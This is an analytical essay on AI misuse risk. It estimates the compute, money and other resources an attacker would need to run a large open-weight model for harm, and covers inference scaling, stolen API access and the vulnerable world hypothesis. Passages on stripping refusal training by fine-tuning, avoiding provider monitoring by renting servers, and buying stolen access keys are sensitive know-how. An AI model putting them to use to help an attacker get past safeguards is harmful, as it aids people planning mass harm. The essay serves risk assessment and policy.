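# What it takes, beyond the model, to turn a cheap AI model into a catastrophic threat

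## What stands between having a dangerous model and causing a catastrophe?

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will use artificial intelligence to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Companies and governments mostly study it by testing models, for example by checking whether a model can answer a virologist's questions or find a flaw in a piece of software. But someone who has a model that can do these things may still lack enough computers to run it, hands-on skill, materials, accomplices, or access to the target. Once a dangerous model is cheap, the number of people who could cause a catastrophe depends a good deal on these other requirements.

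### Weights, inference and copies

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them during training, which is slow and expensive. A company can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. After release, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a few steps of further training, or fine-tuning, can often remove.

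Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and the gap is shrinking, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. On some dangerous subjects the gap has been smaller. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a biology test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Developers can withhold a model's weights at first. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights. But if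 releases continue at close to the recent pace, an ability that only closed models have today will be free to download in about a year.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and every token takes some computing. Inference compute is the computing used to run the model, for one task or in total. A copy is one running session of the model, working on its own task, and many copies can share the same hardware. Someone with more inference compute can run more copies, or can let each one think longer and try more often, which is called inference scaling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits one form of inference scaling, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software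 engineering and science. Two people who download the same model may therefore get different capabilities from it if one has more inference compute.

An attacker who downloads a model needs more than computing power to use it effectively. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights replace a provider's fee with the costs of hardware, engineering, maintenance, and checking the model's output. The money saved by running a cheaper model may be lost again on checking if the model produces more candidate answers and fewer of them are right. An attacker who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will waste attempts on the wrong ones.

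Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round safeguards. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing comparable to a model developer's. Since the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run and modify, Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also raise the main objection to this conclusion, which is that one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. The objection is serious where skill is the barrier, but weaker where computing is, because the altered model is as large as the original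 and needs the same hardware.

Actors with access are the people, groups and states that can obtain and query a dangerous model. Capable actors are the subset who also have everything else needed to cause a catastrophe.

### Two thresholds of catastrophe

How many actors could cause a catastrophe depends on what counts as one, and definitions vary widely. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets the threshold at "civilizational devastation", defined as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts more than a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold also exceeds anything on record. World GDP fell by 15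 per cent or less in the Great Depression, by the estimate Bostrom gives.

California's legislators chose a much lower figure. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The definition, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that is available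 elsewhere in much the same form does not count. An attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step seems to fall outside the definition, however large the damage. The state is now putting the law into effect, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Measured in deaths, Bostrom's threshold is more than twenty million times California's. One of his hypothetical cases falls between the two. Five semi-skilled people work for a year to build a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Set off in a city, it would kill far more than the 50 people in California's threshold. But Bostrom doubts that a world where this was possible would be heading for civilisational devastation, because the great majority of cities might well escape. The claim that very few actors could cause a catastrophe can therefore be true at his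 threshold and false at California's.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's paper is also the source of the most influential argument for expecting the worst. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, later work showed that a bomb requires fissile material, which is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

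In his scenario, secrecy fails first, because other scientists will make the same discovery and some of them will talk. Banning the materials also fails, at least partly, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy one city after another. In the optimistic version, a harsh police state survives without glass or electricity. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one, because the nuclear material is hard to make and partly because of treaties.

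Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion costs about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The obstacle was a material that few could make. Energy was cheap by comparison, and general knowledge of how a bomb works did not stay secret for long.

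Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which he derives from the thought experiment, is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present state of the world, which has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. There is no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that, among billions, some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

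The danger in "easy nukes" comes from a technology that is both very destructive and very easy to use. Bostrom allows some trade-off between the two. If the five-person, one-year project produced a disease able to kill billions from a single release, rather than a small bomb, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years, because one success would be enough. If the weapon destroys one city at a time, it has to be easy enough for hundreds of people to use independently. But the weapon cannot fall far short on either measure. If only a state can build it, it does not put mass destruction in the hands of the residual, though it can cause wars between states, which he treats separately. If anyone can use it but it does little damage, it does not end civilisation. The residual must have "a large enough intersection with the set of empowered actors", and owning a dangerous model does not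 by itself put anyone in that set.

Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. This is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Nielsen used to hold the hypothesis implicitly and now takes both views seriously. He also came to think that the answer depends on accidents of history as well as on physics and the state of technology. For instance, whether a microbe can start a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems have already encountered.

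### The case that capable actors stay few

Someone who accepts everything Bostrom says about the residual can still find a cheap, dangerous model less alarming than "easy nukes". The argument has four premises.

1. Causing a catastrophe requires resources beyond the model.
2. Those resources are scarce.
3. The model does not itself make them cheap.
4. They stay scarce long enough to matter.

If all four hold, capable actors remain far fewer than actors with access.

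Besides the model, an attacker may also need computing, skill, materials, organisation and access to infrastructure. Computing is the hardware, bought or rented, that limits how many copies of the model an attacker can run and for how long. Skill includes both knowledge of the field and the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. Materials are the physical inputs that text cannot replace. Some of them pass through a choke point, which is a supplier or service that many would-be attackers must use and that somebody can watch or control. Organisation lets a group divide up work and carry on after a failure. Access to infrastructure means a way into places and systems closed to the public, such as a laboratory, an industrial plant or a network administrator's account.

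Zhang's list for profiling attackers is similar but adds money, in bands from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time, from under a day to more than six months. Both matter mostly because attackers can use them to get other things they need. Zhang warns against judging an attacker by any one attribute, because a small extremist cell may be poor and badly equipped but know its subject well and have months to spare.

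The word "far" in the conclusion is important for a reason that Bostrom gives in another context. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from an easy, destructive technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a step, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range if the uncertainty spans three to six steps. By the same arithmetic, a requirement that stops half of capable actors achieves little, while one that stops 99 in 100 lowers their number by two steps.

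For any one kind of attack, the argument needs only one binding requirement, meaning one that currently stops an actor from carrying it out. As long as that requirement holds, making the others easier to meet changes little. A critic has to show that every requirement for that attack is unnecessary, common or something the model can supply. But the argument has to hold for every kind of attack, so a single kind with no binding requirement is enough to defeat the conclusion.

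Premise 1 would be false if knowledge were all that anyone lacked to cause some catastrophe. Nielsen imagines a planet where this is the case. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers fire, and its sands are magnesium. The inhabitants have never seen a flame and would find the idea absurd. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that would spread across the sands and burn everything in its path. A model that explained the chemistry would be all they needed. Nothing known on Earth works like that, but Nielsen argues that the inhabitants would have said the same about their planet. Among real threats, cyberattacks come closest, because so much of the work is done on computers.

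Bostrom uses glass and batteries as a counterexample to premise 2. Restricting materials works well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. The premise can be tested by checking what an ingredient costs and how many people have it, provided the figures cover the right people. Laboratory skill is rare in the general population but common among laboratory staff, which is why Bostrom suggests screening them during the years when a new technology still requires specialist training and equipment.

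Most current research bears on Premise 3, which concerns uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from using an AI model compared with having the internet alone. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices who could only search the web. That is strong evidence that models make knowledge easier to get, but much weaker evidence about hands-on work and supplies, which the trial did not test. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the help would have been enough. The premise would fail if people with a model but without the scarce resource regularly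 completed the step that used to require that resource, or if copies of the model could do the work of the missing colleagues.

In premise 4, "long enough to matter" means until defences are in place, so the premise fails if the binding requirement becomes cheap before vaccines, software repairs or controls on suppliers catch up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but rightly warns against treating this as evidence of safety, since the models are improving fast. The premise is harder to satisfy because release is irreversible. A model that only a few hundred groups can exploit when it is released will still be in circulation when computing, equipment and laboratory services cost a fraction of what they do now. California's legislators allowed for a similar possibility. They aimed SB 53 at models that took more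 than 10^26 operations to train, but acknowledged in the same law that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

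## What does it take to run a capable model, once and many times over?

Computing is the easiest thing to price among an attacker's needs beyond the model, because cloud companies publish their rates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model of late 2026, is a good example. It is made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The K3.1 Pro weights came out on 4 November.

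*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on a single index of ability. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months. Both lags are shorter than the six months to a year that Zhang cites, although companies may reach a given level of ability well before they release a model with it.

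### Fitting the model into memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its parameters fit in fast memory attached to the chips. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A trillion parameters need 2,000 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 500 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Storing each parameter in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat because it rounds the numbers.

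Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so users do not have to compress it themselves. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the model would take up 1,400 GB. The download is 1,561 GB because Moonshot stored some parts of the model at 16 bits, according to the cloud company Runpod. K3.1 Pro is the same size.

The extra 160 GB matters in practice. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from another cloud company, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 GB of memory, which is 25 GB too little. Eight of the newer B300 chips have 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB free. The company Unsloth has compressed K3 to an average of less than two bits per parameter, but that version still takes 594 GB and would need 19 of the largest gaming graphics cards.

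Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) estimates that these cost about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) and draw 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's wiring can supply. *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the cost of 64 B200s at 25.6 million yuan. Both estimates are for a company serving many customers. Someone who wants to run a few copies needs only one eight-chip server, which they can rent.

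### How fast one copy runs

To produce a token, the chips must read from memory every parameter the calculation uses. The top speed of a single copy is therefore the memory bandwidth (the data the chips can read per second) divided by the data they read per token. If the chips read 16 GB of parameters per token and the memory delivers 800 GB per second, the copy can write at most 50 tokens a second.

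Most large models now reduce how much they read from memory per token with a design called mixture of experts. The developer splits much of the model into sub-networks, or experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, plus two that are always on. Together with the other always-on parts, that makes 104 billion active parameters, less than 4 per cent of the total. At 4 bits each, they take up 52 GB, and somewhat more in practice because some parts are stored at 16 bits. Memory that delivers 800 GB per second would allow at most 15 tokens a second. If K3 used all its parameters for every token, each token would take nearly two seconds with the same memory.

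The design reduces how many weights the server reads for each token, but not how much memory it needs. The next token may need any of the 896 experts, so the server has to keep all of them in memory. This is why a model can be fairly cheap per token and still need a server that costs as much as a house.

Older chips are not a cheap way to run K3. Spheron describes a setup with 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cannot calculate in 4 bits and have to convert the weights as they go. On that setup, a single copy of the model produced 5.8 tokens a second. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 H100s, more than some companies charge for a B300 server. *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that Nvidia's newest rack-sized systems produce K3's tokens for 96 to 98 per cent less than the H200, a close relative of the H100.

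### Long tasks and the cache

Long tasks require extra memory. At every step, the model uses its instructions, the files it has opened and what it has already written. To avoid processing all of this again for each new token, the software caches intermediate results, and in most models this cache grows with every token. Kimi K3's cache grows less because, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of the model's 93 layers keep a fixed-size record and only the other 24 store something for each earlier token.

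Even so, the cache takes up space that extra copies need. K3 can handle a million tokens at once, but Runpod capped each copy at 128,000 to fit 16 copies on a single B300 server.

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, does most of its computing on input. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* draws on 393 real sessions with a coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In an illustrative session of 20 requests, about 93 per cent of the input came from the cache. Without enough cache memory, an agent would have to process its whole history again at each step.

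### Why a thousand copies cost less than a thousand times one copy

Reading a weight from memory takes the same time whether the chips then use it for one copy or for fifty. Servers therefore generate the next token for many copies together, which is called batching. They read each weight once and apply it to every copy that needs it. Larger batches save more time per copy until the chips reach their maximum calculating speed or the caches fill the memory.

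Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches because different copies use different experts. If K3's router chose at random, 64 copies would together use about 610 of the 896 experts in a layer, 38 times as many as one copy uses, while processing 64 times as many tokens. The always-on parts, which make up roughly half of the active parameters, would still be read only once for all the copies. With a few hundred copies, nearly every expert is already in use, so adding another copy requires reading almost no additional weights.

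Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on one B300 server with 64 requests at a time. The server generated 2,073 tokens a second in total, or 32 per request, at $6.65 per million tokens. On the slow H100 setup, running four copies instead of one raised the total from 5.8 to 14 tokens a second for the same rent.

Batching makes each copy slower, so an operator has to choose between speed and low cost. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference* (2026) compares this to choosing between a race car and a metro bus. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, cutting each user's speed from 200 to 30 tokens a second almost quadrupled the work done per chip and lowered the cost per million tokens from 31 cents to 8. (These costs are much lower than Spheron's mainly because they count input tokens, most of which come from the cache.) Moonshot's prices reflect the same trade-off, since it charges twice as much for a version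 of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

### One copy and a thousand copies for a month

The cost of running a copy depends heavily on what it does, so the estimates below cover two kinds of work over a month of 730 hours.

In the first, each copy gets short prompts and writes continuously at Spheron's 32 tokens a second, or 85 million tokens a month. One server holds 64 such copies, so a thousand copies need 16 servers.

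In the second, each copy is an agent on long tasks. If an agent sends a request as large as the median one in the coding sessions every 30 seconds, it uses about 4,750 tokens a second, nearly all of them input. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second per B300 chip on this sort of work, with each user getting 50 tokens of output a second. At that rate, an eight-chip server can support about ten agents, so a thousand agents need 100 servers.

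**Owned hardware.** SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates that owning and running a B300 costs the largest cloud companies $2.26 an hour, or about $13,000 a month for a server of eight. A small buyer pays more and pays up front. B200s cost about 400,000 yuan each in China in July, so the 16 needed to hold K3.1 Pro would cost about $900,000, not counting servers, networking and electricity.

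In November, Spheron was charging $53.92 an hour to rent an eight-chip B300 server at a "spot" rate, which lets the company take the machine back without notice. Runpod charges $71.92. The median price in August was $7.98 an hour per chip, or about $64 per server, according to an index that Akash Network cites.

Moonshot's paid service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). One request from the long-task agent costs about 5 cents, nine-tenths of it for input.

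| Cost for one month | One copy | 1,000 copies, short prompts | 1,000 copies, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, at the largest companies' costs | $13,000 | $210,000 | $1.3 million |
| Rented | $39,000–53,000 | $630,000–840,000 | $3.9–5.3 million |
| Paid service | $850 (short prompts) or $4,500 (long tasks) | $850,000 | $4.5 million |

On owned or rented hardware, a thousand copies cost 16 or 100 times as much as one, because a single copy leaves most of the server idle. On the paid service, they cost exactly a thousand times as much, because the provider already batches different customers' requests together and even a customer running one copy gets the savings from sharing a server. The service is therefore by far the cheapest way to run a single copy, but at a thousand copies it costs about the same as renting.

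These figures are rough, and a poor setup can cost far more. When the cloud company Lambda split K3 across two servers with 16 B200s and gave it longer inputs, it got 298 tokens a second across 32 requests, about a fourteenth of Spheron's output per chip. The largest buyers can also pay less than the table suggests. SemiAnalysis finds that running K3 on a rack joining 72 of the newest chips costs 70 to 79 per cent less per token than on B300 servers at the same speed.

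The cheapest route is also the easiest to police, because the provider can watch its customers and cut them off. Runpod's shared service also doesn't let customers fine-tune K3. An attacker who wants a version without safeguards will probably have to rent or own a server, which raises the cost of keeping one copy running from a few thousand dollars a month to about $40,000.

Runpod bills rentals by the second, and a newcomer following its guide can go from an empty account to a working K3 in about an hour. Someone who needs the model only for a weekend therefore doesn't need large resources. Tse and colleagues' view that the largest open models are mainly a risk in well-resourced hands holds for sustained use, but not for short rentals.

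### How fast the price is falling

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If prices keep falling by a factor of five to ten per year, the thousand long-task agents that cost $4.5 million a month today would cost between $45,000 and $180,000 a month in two years.

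Chip rents have risen, but an hour of chip time now does more work, thanks to better hardware, better software and smaller models that match older, larger ones. Sarı (2026) reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median hourly rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because the mix of chips on offer changed. The median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

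Part of the saving comes from smaller models, and only people who switch to them get it. The K3.1 Pro weights will still take up 1,561 GB in 2028. An attacker who wants the lower price has to wait for a smaller open model with the same dangerous ability, and a developer that tests its models could notice the ability and withhold the model.

According to a copy of Epoch's 2025 analysis on Longterm Wiki, one top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's score at the start of September 2026, so on that pattern a model running on a gaming card would match it between March and September 2027. Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The models in the analysis had at most 40 billion parameters, one-seventieth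 as many as K3.1 Pro, and a model that small has less room for obscure technical knowledge. I would not expect benchmark scores to fully reflect that gap in knowledge.

### Stolen and resold computing

Criminals may be able to use AI services without paying the provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists stolen or leaked access keys among the risks of paid AI services and notes that malicious actors can misuse the free credits that cloud companies hand out. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to resell access to its AI services. The case is good evidence that people with little money or hacking skill can buy stolen access, but much weaker evidence that such a market could supply millions of dollars of computing month after month.

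Larger thefts are easier to notice because customers read their bills. One copy uses $850 to $4,500 of a paid service a month, which could go unnoticed on a mid-sized company's bill. A thousand long-task agents use $4.5 million a month. A thief would have to spread that over hundreds or thousands of accounts and keep replacing the ones that owners or providers shut down. A thief using stolen access to a closed model would also still face the provider's safeguards and monitoring.

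Hijacking servers would avoid the monitoring, but a thousand agents need about 800 of the newest chips, which are in short supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. These chips do not sit idle for long because paying customers are waiting for them, and their owners have good reason to notice unauthorised use.

Hijacked home computers cannot substitute for servers at present. A model the size of K3.1 Pro would have to be split across dozens of them, and the machines would need to exchange results many times for every token. Chips inside a server do this over very fast links, but home internet connections would make the model extremely slow. A model that fits on a single gaming graphics card avoids this problem, because each infected computer could run its own copy. If models that small gain dangerous abilities, stolen computing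 will become a much more serious problem.

### Who can afford what

An individual with $5,000 can run one long-task agent on a paid service for a month, or rent a private server for three or four days. The same budget would cover a thousand short-prompt copies for an hour, if the 16 servers they need are available. Those servers cost between $860 and $1,150 an hour, plus about as much again while the model loads. An individual couldn't afford to run that many copies for long.

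A criminal gang that can spend $1 million a year could rent one or two servers all year, enough to run 64 to 128 copies of the model on short prompts or 10 to 20 agents on long tasks. It could instead spend the whole sum running a thousand copies on short prompts for about a month. Running a thousand agents on long tasks for a year would cost around $50 million, which almost no gang could afford.

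A large company can run the same thousand agents on its own hardware for about $16 million a year, which is an ordinary expense for it. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even a fairly poor state can afford the agents, though it may have trouble getting the chips.

The limit on gangs will probably disappear first. If prices keep falling by a factor of five to ten a year, running a thousand agents with today's abilities will cost between $500,000 and $2 million a year by the end of 2028.

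## Can extra computing time make a modest model dangerous?

Inference scaling takes three main forms. The model can reason for longer in a single attempt, testing ideas and correcting mistakes as it goes. It can make many separate attempts at the same problem. Several copies can also divide up the task and check each other's results. If these methods work well enough, a model that looks harmless in ordinary tests could be dangerous when used by someone willing to pay for more tokens.

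### Ord's two effects

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford considers what would happen if developers improved AI mainly by using more computing power for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. For years they had mostly trained bigger models, but from late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, they also got large gains by letting models run for longer before answering.

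The chips used to train a leading model can later run "millions" of copies of it, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But if a given level of performance needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. The first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers.

When most of the cost is inference rather than training, model weights are less valuable to a thief, who avoids paying for training but still has to pay for inference. For the same reason, open weights become somewhat less useful and less worrying, and it matters more who has the computing power.

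Ord also describes an opposite effect, in which extra computing time makes more models dangerous. An attacker who needs only a few hard answers, such as information for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't have to run a model at scale. They can use much more computing time on each answer and get by with a weaker model. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. The weaker model would fall below California's threshold of 10^26. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, such as some mathematics and programming. He also notes that current methods often reach a plateau, after which more computing doesn't help.

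The first effect may not last. Developers can use a model's slow, expensive reasoning to produce good answers, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It eventually played at a professional level without search, though it was far stronger with it. Ord is unsure whether the method will work as well for language models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, replying to a related argument of his, notes that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly anyway. At the five- to tenfold yearly fall in *The Price of Progress*, that cost would fall a hundredfold in two to three years.

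### A hundred attempts at 2 per cent

The second effect depends on whether a weak model can succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. After 200 attempts, the chance is 98 per cent.

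In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, because some problems are much harder for the model than others. Suppose a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time on average, but has a 4 per cent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve 98 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 49 per cent overall. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the simple formula, applied to an average success rate, gives an upper limit on the share of problems solved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when there are enough very hard problems, the failure rate falls only as a power of the number of attempts. Each halving of the failure rate then takes several times as many attempts as the last.

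An attacker usually doesn't know whether a particular task is hopeless. In the example above, someone who has failed 100 times should be 98 per cent sure that the task is in the hopeless half, and further attempts are probably a waste of money.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the number of problems a weak model solves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 try to fix real software problems. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them in one attempt and 56 per cent at least once in 250 attempts. The best system of the time fixed 43 per cent in one attempt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's failures were not independent, or 250 attempts would have fixed practically every problem.

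Recent models show the same shortfall. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 per cent of the auditing tasks with one attempt and 87 per cent with eight. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 99.99 per cent with eight.

Switching to another model helps less than it would if models failed independently. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests. All ten models failed the same 44 chains on their first attempt, whereas only 0.2 such chains would be expected if failures were independent. After every model had made eight attempts, 19 chains were still unsolved. When two models both failed a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

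### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer among 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can identify it. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a very small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 1B, at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model got about 27 per cent right on a single attempt and produced at least one correct answer for 88 per cent of the problems. But its most common answer was correct for only 45 per cent, and this figure hardly changed after 64 attempts. When the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to be the most common one.

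Automatic checkers solve this problem when they are accurate. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a proof assistant checks whether a proof is valid. But many checkers let some wrong answers through. If a model is right 2 per cent of the time and its checker accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, then only 29 per cent of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. Once the paper counted the harm from these, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It concluded that no amount of resampling would let a weak enough model match a single attempt by a strong one.

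Some wrong answers hurt an attacker more than others. A program that fails in private wastes a few seconds, but a mistake that alerts the target or uses up a rare material may end the attempt.

### How performance rises with the token budget

Some of the best measurements of longer reasoning come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which almost anyone can afford.

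In other subjects, the effect of extra computing time varies a lot. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six closed models much larger computing budgets than usual on five public tests. They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right.

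| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | One long attempt → ten shorter ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
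| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, so they are uncertain. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual computing budgets were already large. On HealthBench, longer attempts raised scores by almost nothing and ten separate attempts raised them a great deal, but the graders had scoring guides written by doctors. Someone without a guide would have no reliable way to choose among the ten answers.

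On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could keep submitting answers gained 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told them whether each answer was right, compared with 9 points without this feedback. Without feedback, most models stopped making progress long before the money ran out. On the mathematics, medical and SWE-Bench Pro tests, at least 92 per cent of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating the same answer.

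Longer tasks also need more tokens because they involve more work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people should distinguish this increase from using more compute to raise a model's ability.

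A rough calculation from AISI's figures suggests that giving the best models twenty times more tokens helped about as much as 13 months of progress in models. AISI estimated the length, in human working time, of cyber tasks that these models complete 80 per cent of the time. This rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million, AISI had found that the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, and a sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings. Some of the gain from the larger budget must come from letting models finish tasks they could already do.

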